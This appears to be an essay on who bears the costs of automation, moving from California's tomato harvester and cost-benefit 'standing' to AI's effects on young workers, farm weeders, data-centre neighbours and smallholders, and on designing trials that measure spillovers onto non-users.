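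Some other costs are missing from the table. Machines scoop up soil along with tomatoes, and Science for the People put the cost of removing dirt and trash at $75 million in 1975, or about $10 a ton. The growers' saving of $7.25 would have been about $12 in 1975 prices. Canneries had to wash hand-picked tomatoes too, so the harvester accounts for only part of the cleaning cost, but even half of that cost would reduce the saving substantially.

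### Standing in cost-benefit analysis

Whether the analyst counts the braceros could decide the result. If the pay lost was $7.90 a ton and all of it counts, the growers could not have compensated everyone. If 85% of it belonged to braceros and the analyst leaves them out, the counted loss falls to about $1.19 a ton, which the growers could easily have covered.

Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae named this problem in *The Issue of Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1986). In law, standing is the right to bring a case. In cost-benefit analysis, a person has standing if the analyst includes her gains and losses in the total. Typical disputes are over whether foreigners and people not yet born have standing. The analysis cannot settle these disputes, because the analyst has to know whose gains and losses to include before adding them up.

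Official guidance usually decides whose gains and losses count by nationality or residence. The 2003 edition of Circular A-4, the American government's main instructions for analysing regulations, tells agencies to focus on "citizens and residents of the United States" and to report effects abroad separately. It isn't obvious whether a man who spent two months a year in California would have counted as a resident.

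An analyst might also leave out the braceros because Congress had already ended their jobs. This assumes that they would have lost the work even without the harvester, which evidence could disprove. Leaving them out because they were Mexican is a decision about standing, or whose losses count, and evidence about the harvester's effects can't settle it. A government may have special duties to its own citizens, but those are a reason to help citizens first, not to ignore a bracero's lost wages. Reporting such losses separately is better than omitting them, as long as somebody looks at them.

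In the invented valley, the AI tool is worth $150,000 a year if everyone has standing. Suppose half the pickers' losses fall on foreign workers with H-2A visas and an analyst leaves those workers out. The total rises to $450,000, though nobody is better off. It would rise by the same amount if the pickers had earned back half their losses in other jobs.

### Distributional weights

Counting everyone's dollars equally still treats $100 lost by a picker as no worse than $100 lost by a landowner. A distributional weight corrects for this by multiplying a poorer person's gains and losses. A common formula is

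weight = (reference income / person's income)^η,

where η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 0, all the weights are 1. The British Treasury's manual for appraising policies, the Green Book, has suggested a value of 1.3. Someone with half the reference income then has a weight of about 2.5.

In the valley, let the weight be 1 for the farms and the neighbouring households, and w for the pickers and smallholders. The tool breaks even when

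$1,000,000 − $100,000 − (w × $750,000) = 0,

which gives w = 1.2. With η at 1.3, a picker would reach that weight with an income only 13% below the reference income.

| What the analyst counts | Yearly total |
|---|---|
| Subscribing farms only | +$1,000,000 |
| Everyone | +$150,000 |
| Everyone, if pickers earn back half their loss | +$450,000 |
| Everyone, with a weight of 2 on pickers and smallholders | −$600,000 |
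| Everyone, with the weight of 2 and half the pickers' loss earned back | $0 |

The tool's effects on the farms are the same in every row. A vendor could defend any of the first three totals without inventing a number, so there is good reason to ask for the whole table.

Governments disagree about whether to use weights. Britain allows but does not require them. In the United States, a 2023 revision of Circular A-4 let agencies use them and gave 1.4 as a suggested value for η, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the government to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 edition. That edition calls for a separate description of how a rule affects different groups. An agency can therefore report that low-paid workers would lose, but this does not have to change the total.

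Many economists object that weights are a wasteful way to help the poor. A government using a weight of 2 would reject the valley's tool. It could instead allow the tool, take $850,000 from the farms and give it to the losers. The losers would then be as well off as before, and the farms would keep $150,000. This objection is strong if the government makes the payment. If it doesn't, only rejecting the tool protects the pickers.

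### Compensation that nobody pays

Schmitz and Seckler wrote that the tomato pickers had no union, so they neither demanded nor received compensation. Martin and Hall describe agreements that unions did win for dockworkers when shipping containers arrived and for meat-packers when their plants were automated. The federal government helped people who lost work to imports, the reorganization of the railways and the expansion of parks, but it had no such program for workers displaced by a harvester that a public university had helped to invent.

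The pickers' silence was weak evidence that they accepted the loss. The Bracero program had made organizing very difficult, because growers could use imported workers to break strikes. California did not bring farm workers into its unemployment insurance until 1975, six years after machines had almost completely taken over the harvest. By 1977 farm workers had a union, and its spokesman asked the state legislature to halt the research until there was a way to compensate the people it displaced.

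Compensating the losers also requires someone to identify them. Charlton, Taylor and colleagues wrote in *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* (2019) that most of them were "not even identified". Few people had tried to find them. In 1977, a University of California vice-president told legislators that none of its 1,500 agricultural scientists was studying the effects of the university's research on society. The legislature considered requiring such studies but dropped the idea after the university lobbied against it.

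Even a willing government would have found it hard to decide who qualified. About 700,000 people did some paid farm work in California each year, and Martin and Hall say that the vast majority did less than ten days of it. Excluding these casual workers from a fund would miss real losses, but including them would encourage people to pick tomatoes for a few days to qualify. The fund could instead base payments on what each person had earned from tomatoes before it was announced. Nobody could then qualify by starting work after the announcement, and people who had worked only a few days would receive little. Payments would still depend on payroll records, and many growers had hired their pickers through contractors.

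Martin and Hall report that labour researchers usually prefer general help, such as retraining for anyone out of work, because it treats people in similar positions alike. In *Can U.S. Farm Workers Be Replaced by Machines?*, Martin (2024) recalls a similar proposal from 1970, when economists urged the government to train farm workers for other jobs before machines displaced them. General help is easier to run than a fund for tomato pickers, and it would reach people whose losses nobody can trace to a particular machine. But it may pay a displaced picker much less than she lost, and it leaves the growers and processors with all of their gains.

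People have long disagreed about whether a change is justified when the gainers could compensate the losers but don't. Fuller and colleagues report that Schmitz and Seckler thought nobody could recommend such a change based on the total alone. Doing so assumes that a dollar means as much to the person who gains it as to the person who loses it, which the Kaldor-Hicks test was supposed to avoid assuming. The usual reply is that gains and losses even out over many changes, so that someone who loses from one machine gains from the next. The economist Theodore Schultz answered that losses tend to pile up on the same occupations and places. Martinez's working life supports Schultz, since the harvester ended his best-paid work as a picker and the electronic sorter then eliminated the job that had replaced it.

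If compensation is possible, the change produces enough for everyone to come out ahead. That is a good reason to make the change and pay the losers, but a poor reason to make it and pay them nothing, because an unpaid picker is no better off than if compensation had been impossible. An unpaid loss can still be acceptable on other grounds, but these need separate arguments. For example, the loss may be small, the loser may be richer than the people who gain, or the change may make food cheaper for millions of poor families.

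The Kaldor-Hicks test also assumes that compensation costs nothing to deliver. In the valley, the farms would have $150,000 left after compensating 650 pickers, smallholders and households. If it cost more than about $231 a year to find each one, work out their loss and send the money, the farms could not pay everyone in full and still gain.

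## Workers, neighbours and smallholders affected by AI today

Hardly anyone counted the people who lost work to the tomato harvester at the time. Economists are tracking AI's effects much more closely, using payroll records that are only a few months old. But the clearest sign of harm so far is among young people who weren't hired, and payroll records only cover people who have jobs.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

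The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month on those payrolls up to June 2026. It ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over their tasks, and divided them into fifths.

| Group | Change in employment since November 2022 |
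|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, other three fifths | +10% |

Employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI is at 89% of its 2022 level. That is 19% lower than the 110% it would have reached if these workers had kept pace with their peers. Experienced workers show no such gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

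Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them, even though the rate at which they left those jobs also fell. Payroll records include workers who later lose their jobs, but not people whom no firm hired. The study can therefore estimate how many jobs are missing, but not who would have held them or what those people are doing instead.

The decline in employment was greatest in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly for help with their own work. Base pay hardly changed, though the figures leave out bonuses, overtime and tips.

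Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused this gap, and their own checks give reasons for caution. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. Something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt graduates' prospects. Alternatively, AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a national survey, the American Community Survey, which is small enough to be chance.

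Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI diagnosis flawed and suggested the rise in interest rates shortly before ChatGPT appeared as one rival explanation. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates are a poor explanation for a fall concentrated among beginners. The later data support their reply. The 18-point gap barely changes after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it kept widening after rates had begun to fall.

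### Studies that find little effect

Public data also show a relative decline for young workers. But in the national household survey that *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses, the number of young people in exposed jobs barely changed, and they fell behind because other groups grew.

Researchers at the regional Federal Reserve banks disagree about which people are moving into work less often. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI because people took longer to find new jobs. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, likewise found that job-finding had slowed more in those occupations. The Dallas Fed instead attributed the fall in young people's employment mainly to fewer of them going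 straight into work from outside the workforce, as students do when they graduate.

Official unemployment figures generally count only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks, so they leave out a graduate who has stopped looking for the summer. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, added people who wanted a job but weren't looking, which raised recent graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points. Even on this wider measure, they found no significant increase in unemployment in the summer of 2026.

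The most detailed evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and office clerks, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out average effects of more than 2% in either direction on chatbot users' pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. They also found the decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but firms that encouraged chatbots had not cut back on young workers more than other firms.

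This is hard to reconcile with the simple account that firms buy chatbots and stop hiring juniors. However, the comparison has the same weakness as the voucher trial in Karnataka. It would not detect a fall in hiring that also occurred at firms without chatbots, perhaps because they expect to adopt them soon or are losing business to rivals that already use them. The Danish records end in December 2024, and the models have become far more capable since.

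Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others. They found no difference in total employment between firms that used AI heavily and other firms.

The evidence on pay is less settled. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, reported that real wage growth had slowed by 6.7% in occupations that use AI heavily, and by 10.7% among the lowest-paid quarter. They found no effect on employment, the reverse of the payroll study's result. Low-paid Americans' wages rose unusually fast just after the pandemic and then more slowly, which could explain much of this pattern without AI.

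The Brookings Institution review *Research on AI and the labor market* concludes that the evidence is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. That seems too cautious about the slowdown in hiring young people, which several independent sources show, but reasonable about its cause. AI probably accounts for some of the slowdown, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

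### Robots that weed vegetables

AI is also taking over physical work on farms, mainly weeding. Camera-guided weeders kill weeds with blades, lasers or small doses of herbicide. They are trained to distinguish weeds from crops using many pictures of lettuces and other plants, but none of people.

UC ANR, the University of California's farm research and advice division, reported trials in which such machines reduced later hand weeding of lettuce by four hours an acre. Ag Alert's *Smart sprayers slash farm labor and herbicide costs* reports that the vegetable grower TopFlavor said a smart sprayer saved it $500,000 in labour costs, roughly the price of the machine, over the seven-month 2025 season in California's Salinas Valley. If an hour of weeding costs a farm $25, that is 20,000 hours, or about 17 people working full time all season. The saving is measured against the previous season, so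 a year with fewer weeds could explain part of it.

Some displaced weeders find other work on the same farm. Western Growers (2024), a growers' association, reported that after Braga Fresh bought a laser weeder, it needed 54 people for hand weeding and moved another 21 to jobs such as harvesting, where it was short of workers. This is the best outcome to expect, and a growers' association has good reason to publicize it. Four fewer hours of weeding an acre could mean either that a worker moved to a harvest crew or that she had no work that week. Someone would have to follow the workers from farm to farm to find out which.

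### People who live near data centres

A chatbot's developer has records of its users' conversations, and a data centre's operator knows how much power and water the building uses. Neither needs to record a neighbour's asthma or electricity bill, so outsiders have to measure these effects, and the results vary widely from place to place.

The effect on electricity bills is the best documented. PJM runs the power grid in all or part of 13 states, including Ohio and Virginia, and pays power stations to be available when demand is high. In 2025 its independent market monitor recalculated the results of an auction for these payments as if there were no data centres. It found that data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total for one year. That is about $140 for each person in the region, though businesses pay part of it.

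The industry replies that large customers can make power cheaper for everyone else by helping to pay for existing lines and power stations. In support of this, a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found that American states where demand grew fastest in the years to 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. A data centre can lower or raise other customers' prices, depending on how much new equipment it needs and who pays for it. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours at 10 cents each. If a data centre increases sales by 25% and needs no new equipment, the price falls to 8 cents. If it needs another $50 million a year of lines and power stations, the price rises to 12 cents unless the data centre pays for them.

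Much of the dispute is therefore about whether spare capacity remains. Virginia's legislative auditors concluded in 2024 that data centres were paying their share at the time, but that further growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

A data centre's water use depends heavily on how it is cooled. The same auditors found that most of Virginia's data centres use no more water than a large office building. But in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Residents learned this only after the city had gone to court to keep the figure from a newspaper, arguing that it was Google's trade secret.

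Evidence on air pollution is more limited, and much of it comes from models of how smoke spreads. In Memphis, Tennessee, the company xAI ran a data centre partly on gas turbines, which emit nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs. In 2025 researchers at the University of Tennessee found that peak levels of the gas near the site had risen by 79%. That June, the city commissioned two days of tests, which found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered but did not cover ozone. Neither study measured illness. Two days of tests are too few to establish that the air is safe, and a higher peak doesn't show how much more of the gas residents breathed over the year.

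### The ballot measures of November 2026

Unlike the valley's pickers, some of these neighbours have been able to vote on data centres. CNBC, quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026), counted 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November 2026. Data centres lost 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Six such votes had taken place earlier in the year, and *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) lists three more to come.

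Ohio had 21 of the data centre measures on the ballot. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 homes, and five others banned all data centres. Voters worried about water, electricity, noise and land use. Supporters pointed to jobs, investment and property tax. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that voters also wanted local control.

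The votes show what residents want, but they don't measure harm, since people can vote against a data centre because of something they fear. They also reflect some harms better than others. Noise and lost groundwater mostly affect people nearby, who had a vote, while higher electricity bills are spread across the whole grid, including places where people had no vote. If a town turns a data centre away and the company builds it in the next county, the town loses the tax revenue but may still pay more for power.

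### Maps of small farms

Smallholders are more often misrepresented in the data than absent from it. Satellites photograph every farm, but a small plot gives a computer very little to work with. Many crop maps use images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, in which a pixel covers 10 metres by 10. The pixels at the edge of a plot often take in part of a neighbour's field or a row of trees, and small plots are mostly edge. For square plots that line up neatly with the pixels:

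| Plot | Pixels | Share on the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hectares | 400 | 19% |
| 1 hectare | 100 | 36% |
| 0.25 hectares | 25 | 64% |
| 0.09 hectares | 9 | 89% |

In *Eyes in the Sky, Boots on the Ground* (2020), David Lobell and colleagues harvested whole maize plots in Uganda and compared the weight of the crop with estimates from the Sentinel-2 satellites. On maize-only plots over 0.1 hectares, the satellite estimates captured half of the variation in yields. These were less accurate where farmers had planted other crops among the maize, as many smallholders do. Estimates made without any measurements from the ground were also about a tonne per hectare too high. An insurer that relied on those could refuse to pay a farmer whose crop had failed.

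Satellites were still much better than asking farmers, whose reports explained less than 1% of the variation. A government that stopped using satellite maps because they are unfair to smallholders could easily end up with worse information about those farmers. Measuring more small and mixed plots would help, because the problem here is too few accurate records.

### Coffee, cocoa and the EU deforestation law

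Some smallholders could soon lose buyers because of mapping errors. The European Union Deforestation Regulation (EUDR) covers seven commodities, including coffee, cocoa and palm oil. Companies must show that their goods are legal, can be traced to the plot where they grew, and did not come from land cleared of forest after 2020. After two postponements, the law is due to apply to large and medium-sized companies from 30 December 2026 and to smaller ones from 30 June 2027, according to FoodNavigator's *Will the EUDR block smallholder farms from Europe?* (2026).

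Many smallholders grow coffee or cocoa under taller trees. The law treats this land as farmland, but from above it can look like forest. If a map labels a plot as forest in 2020 and the farmer later prunes her shade trees, a new image may show the coffee bushes, and software may report that she cut down a forest.

Even a fairly accurate map could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 farmers have one plot each, and 20 of those plots lost forest after 2020. A map that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 18 farmers correctly and 49 wrongly.

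A company may use other evidence to show that a plot complies, and the European Commission's map of forests in 2020 is not binding. But sending someone to check a one-hectare farm can cost as much as checking a 100-hectare farm, for a hundredth of the crop. Traders also can no longer mix certified and ordinary goods in transit, as they used to, unless they can show that the whole consignment complies. Many traders would probably find it cheaper to drop a smallholder whose plot is in doubt than to investigate.

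These farmers are decision subjects, although they may not know the software exists. The pickers they hire are absent parties, and would lose work along with them. FoodNavigator reports a widespread belief that smallholders, especially in Asia, will lose access to the European market, and IISD's *Smallholders and the European Union Deforestation Regulation* examines ways for them to keep it. The law hasn't taken effect, so nobody can yet measure how many smallholders will lose their buyers, or how many will lose them because of a map. The law's purpose is to protect forests, which benefits many people who will never appear in its records.

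### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

AI can also help people who supplied none of its data. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states text messages forecasting, up to four weeks ahead, when the monsoon would reach their area. The forecasts combined AI weather models from Google and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with 125 years of Indian rainfall records. The models learned from weather data, so they could be useful to smallholders without any data about them.

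Farmers who sow too early can lose their seed in a dry spell, and those who sow too late have a shorter growing season. In follow-up telephone surveys in two states, 31% to 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions. This shows that those farmers used the forecasts, but not that they earned more.

An earlier trial in 250 villages in Telangana, by Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues, provides better evidence that forecasts can help, though it used a forecast from before the current AI models. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted substantially less land, while those who got good news spent more on seed and other inputs. Farmers who plant less land presumably also hire fewer workers, so a forecast that saves a farmer from a bad investment may cost a landless labourer several days' pay. An evaluation of the program would need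 to survey labourers as well as the farmers who received the messages.

### The case that farm history is reassuring

Farming lost most of its workers without causing lasting mass unemployment. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2% are today. Tommaso Porzio, Federico Rossi and Gabriella Santangelo found in 2022 that nearly half of the worldwide decline in farm employment during the twentieth century came from new generations entering the labour market and choosing other work.

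The best reason to be calm about the hiring figures is that AI may mainly be reducing the number of beginners in an occupation. Beginners can still train for something else, which a 50-year-old bookkeeper would find much harder. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs expects American firms to go on hiring and firing few people for another year. AI may also make it easier to change jobs. The earnings of the Danish chatbot users who switched occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, though people who switch may be unusually ambitious.

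Charlton, Hill and Taylor (2022), in *Automation and social impacts*, conclude that farm automation is unlikely to cause unemployment when farms adopt it because wages are rising and workers are scarce, but could when governments subsidize it. They also expect new jobs in storing, processing and transporting a larger crop. Vegetable growers who can't find enough weeders fit the first case fairly well. It is less clear that firms use chatbots because they can't find enough graduates. New graduates' unemployment rate had reached 5.6% by early 2026, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

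### The case that farm history is misleading

Displaced farm workers did best when they had other work to go to. A general-purpose AI model might be able to do that other work too, which a tomato harvester could not. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, in *What will AI mean for the labour market?*, compares AI to steam and electricity, which changed many industries at once. If a model can do bookkeeping, customer service and translation, a bookkeeper loses her job and her best alternatives at the same time. By the formula for farm wages, the same loss of work would then reduce pay by more.

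How fast an occupation shrinks also matters. If careers last about 40 years, roughly 2.5% of workers retire each year. An occupation that halves over 30 years shrinks by about 2.3% a year, which retirement alone could cover. One that halves in five years shrinks by 13% a year, so most of the people who leave have to find other jobs. Resignations would help in both cases, but only if there are other jobs to take.

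Farming has sometimes changed quickly. California's tomato harvest went from almost no machines to almost all machines in about five years. For anyone who expects AI to spread quickly, the tomato harvester is a better comparison than the slow decline of farming over a century, though a less reassuring one.

Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, said that the workers whom AI is most likely to replace are not the ones who gain from using it. The hardest argument to answer is that displaced workers may have no new jobs to move to. People who left farms could work in factories and offices that needed them. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses, which found new work through decades of technical change until tractors and lorries could do all of it. If AI eventually learns new tasks as quickly as people do, the new jobs could go to machines too. Unlike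 horses, people can vote for taxes and own shares in the machines, but that would replace their wages only if they did so.

Labour data up to the summer of 2026 don't show alternative jobs disappearing across the economy, and in August Athreya described the effects so far as muted (*AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring*, 2026). This counts against predictions that mass displacement would already have happened, but it is weak evidence about the next ten years, because the models keep improving and firms take time to reorganize around them. Farm history is a good guide to which people to look for, such as those without other work and workers on farms that never bought the machine, but a poor guide to how many there will be.

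### Local and scattered harm

A harvester's effects were concentrated in particular valleys and months, while AI's effects on office work are spread across many cities and employers. One advantage is that a town that loses a few junior jobs keeps its shops and schools, but scattered losses are harder to find. The drum seeder trial could compare whole villages, but there is no similar national market for junior programmers that AI hasn't affected, so researchers have to compare occupations that may differ in other ways.

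People who lose out also find it harder to organize when they are scattered. Rioters in 1830 knew which barn held the threshing machine, and residents of Ohio towns knew which building they were voting on. But a graduate who gets no interviews can't tell whether the cause is AI, interest rates or her own application, and she is unlikely to meet the other people who would have been hired.

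## Measuring effects on people outside the data

Scattered losses are hard to find, but researchers can sometimes measure them by planning a study around people who don't use the technology. An ordinary randomized trial gives a technology to some people, withholds it from others and compares the two groups. This works for a painkiller, because one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient's headache, but it can fail for a harvesting machine or a chatbot, because people who don't have the technology may earn less when others do.

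### Direct effects and spillovers

The function Y(d, D) gives a person's outcome, such as yearly pay, where d is 1 if the person adopted the technology and 0 if not, and D is the share of the market that adopted it.

- The direct effect, Y(1, D) − Y(0, D), is the difference that adopting makes to a person when a share D of the market has adopted.
- The spillover, Y(0, D) − Y(0, 0), is the difference that other people's adoption makes to someone who hasn't adopted.
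- The total effect on an adopter, Y(1, D) − Y(0, 0), compares her outcome with what it would have been if nobody had adopted. It equals the direct effect plus the spillover.

The average effect on everyone in the market is D times the direct effect, plus the spillover. *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?* (2026) credits Hudgens and Halloran (2008) with defining effects of this kind.

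Suppose 100 people in a town are looking for work, employers have 40 jobs to fill, and an AI tool helps people write better applications.

| People who find work | Nobody uses the tool | Half use it | Everyone uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | – | 25 of 50 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Non-users | 40 of 100 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | – |

Suppose 100 people in a town compete for 40 jobs, and half of them use an AI tool that helps them find work. Users have a 50% chance of getting a job and non-users have a 30% chance, whereas everyone would have a 40% chance if nobody used the tool. The direct effect is 20 percentage points, the spillover is −10 and the total effect on a user is +10. The average effect is 0.5 × 20 − 10 = 0, because 40 people find work whether or not anyone uses the tool. A trial that compared users with non-users would show only the 20-point difference. If the tool costs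 $30 a person to run and employers end up with no better workers, the town is $1,500 worse off. A government that relied on the trial and bought the tool for everyone would spend $3,000 and create no jobs. Enrolling more people from the same town would make the trial's estimate more precise but would not correct for the spillover.

In the invented valley, the pickers cannot adopt the AI tool, so d is always 0 for them and the spillover is the tool's whole effect on them. A trial that randomized farms would put the pickers in neither group. Subscribing farms gain $10,000 each and smallholders lose $3,000 each, so an analyst who used the smallholders as the comparison group would count their loss as a benefit of the tool and estimate a gain of $13,000 a farm.

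### Ways to measure spillovers

Researchers can randomize whole markets, as the Telangana trial randomized villages. They can then estimate Y(0, 0) from the markets without the technology, provided few people move or trade between markets. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) advises choosing the unit of randomization according to how an AI system works. If software gives each patient a diagnosis, researchers can randomize patients, but if a hospital or school cannot limit a system to particular people, they have to randomize hospitals or schools.

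Comparing whole markets gives the average effect of a technology, but it doesn't separate the effect on adopters from the effect on non-adopters, because people who choose to adopt usually differ from those who don't. Researchers can separate the two effects by randomly choosing what share of people in each market will receive the technology, then randomly choosing which people receive it.

Neither design helps absent parties unless somebody collects data on them. Caunedo and Kala also randomized twice, by village and then by farm, but left hired workers out of their welfare estimate. Brownstone, by contrast, surveyed the transplanters by telephone. A study of the valley would need a list of pickers from before the tool arrived, because those who lose their jobs and leave are the hardest to find afterwards.

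Existing records can replace some interviews. Researchers could use payroll records to follow a picker from one farm to the next, land records to track leases passing from smallholders to subscribers, and health records to look for illness near a data centre. Using these records costs less than running a survey and doesn't depend on people answering the phone. But the records leave out workers paid in cash and tenants without a written lease, and privacy law may prevent researchers from linking them.

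### The French job-placement experiment

*Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) is a good example of randomizing twice. It tested whether a French program for unemployed graduates created jobs or only helped some people get jobs at the expense of others. The government paid private agencies to give each job seeker a dedicated caseworker, who was supposed to meet them at least once a week. The job seekers were under 30, had at least a two-year degree and had generally been looking for stable work for six months or more.

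Crépon and colleagues sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned one market to each of five shares: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. In each market, they then offered the program to that share of eligible job seekers, chosen at random. The main results cover 11,806 people who did not report having a job at the start, and the outcome is whether they had long-term work eight months later.

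| Comparison | Difference in long-term employment |
|---|---|
| People offered help and others in the same areas | +2.5 points |
| People not offered help and people in areas without the program | −2.1 points |
| People offered help and people in areas without the program | +0.4 points |

The rows show the direct effect, the spillover and the total effect of an offer. An ordinary trial would have measured only the direct effect, and the program would have looked like a success. The spillover is significant only at the 10% level, but there is other evidence that it was real: it was −7.7 points in the weakest job markets, where people were competing for fewer openings.

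J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, says the total effect was tiny partly because only 35% of those offered help enrolled. That figure includes people who already had work. Among those without a job, the group the table is based on, 43% enrolled. Those who didn't enroll faced stiffer competition and got no extra help.

A comparison within the same areas suggests that the program led 57 of every 1,000 people who enrolled to find long-term jobs. A comparison with areas that had no program lowers that number to 36. Crépon and colleagues estimate that, for every 1,000 people who enrolled, 48 of the roughly 2,300 who did not take part went without such jobs as a result. That would be a net loss of 12 jobs, though the margin of error easily includes zero. The program cost €585 more per person than the ordinary service, or about €10,000 for each of the 57 jobs if the spillover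 is ignored. Participants found those jobs roughly four months sooner than they otherwise would have, and even their gains had disappeared within a year.

The experiment had less power to detect spillovers than its design suggests. On average, eligible graduates made up only 19% of the young people looking for the same kinds of work. Raising the share of eligible graduates who were offered help from 25% to 75% therefore raised the share of all competitors who were offered it by just 9.5 points, and the researchers could not show that the spillover grew with that share.

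The researchers also had no data on ineligible job seekers, such as people without degrees who wanted the same jobs. In their slides for *Job Placement and Displacement* (2012), they asked, "Do we have the right labor market?" If the program displaced some of these people too, the count of 48 is too low. Confidentiality rules kept the researchers from linking participants to tax or social security records. The unemployment register was a poor substitute because it often didn't show whether someone had left it for a job or had given up looking.

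### What AI evaluations cover

AI evaluations mostly test what a model produces. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) proposed also studying how people use a system and how it affects society, the economy and the environment. Its review of evaluations up to October 2023 found few of either kind.

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) make a similar proposal in *Reality Check*, borrowing methods from the evaluation of public programs. They would first write down how a system is supposed to improve on the present situation, then watch people use it in ordinary conditions. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a scoring guide whose criteria include evidence that a system's benefits outweigh its harms, taking into account who receives them. It would be right to ask the valley's vendor for this evidence, but the vendor couldn't provide it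 without data on the pickers.

Randomized trials of AI usually measure only the people in the trial. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) lists 14 experiments, all comparing learners with and without access to AI. This is a sensible way to test whether AI helps people learn. But if the learners are competing for a fixed number of university places, one student's higher score may mean that another student loses a place, as in the town with 40 jobs.

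*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports higher sales in field experiments at an online retailer. It acknowledges that some of the gain may be spending that shoppers moved from other products or times, and it does not determine what would happen if rival platforms used the same technology.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines and says that earlier standards neglected spillovers. It recommends randomizing whole groups where AI use is likely to spread. However, it treats spillovers mainly as contamination, such as when someone in the comparison group secretly uses a chatbot, and the outcomes it considers are those of participants. Preventing contamination improves the estimate of the direct effect, but people outside the data experience only the spillover. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial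 Intelligence Regulation* (2026) says that randomization cannot establish whether the measured outcome represents the claimed benefit, so even a perfect trial of farm profits would not support a claim that the tool is good for the valley.

It is hard to say how many evaluations cover non-users. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, along with 248 later sources. Only 8% of the developers' reports, about 15, covered the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. The study left out wider effects on inequality and jobs because these depend on how people use a model, so it can't show how often anyone measures effects on people such as the pickers. But developers who seldom report on the workers behind their own data probably report even less on outsiders. One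 developer said in an interview that evaluations often happen only if they help the product or the business, or "if regulation forces us".

Outside researchers have recently studied some non-users, as in the American payroll study, the Danish survey and the air pollution research in Memphis. These studies show that such research is feasible, but none was a randomized trial, and none estimated how a particular model affected people who don't use it.

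### Cost and delay

Market-level trials are expensive. People in one valley share employers and weather, so interviewing another of them adds less information than interviewing someone elsewhere. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of people surveyed in each market and ρ measures how alike they are. With 50 people per market and a ρ of 0.05, a study needs about 3.5 times as many people as a trial that randomized individuals.

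Vendors can avoid part of this cost because they often release a product gradually. They could choose at random which regions get it first and survey people in the regions still waiting. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial, and *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) recommends such trials for surgical AI, randomized by surgeon or hospital. A vendor with customers in only one valley couldn't run one, but a government could pay for a single trial of harvesting software in general. It would be reasonable to expect a trial for a system that could change wages across a region, though requiring one for every small product would be wasteful.

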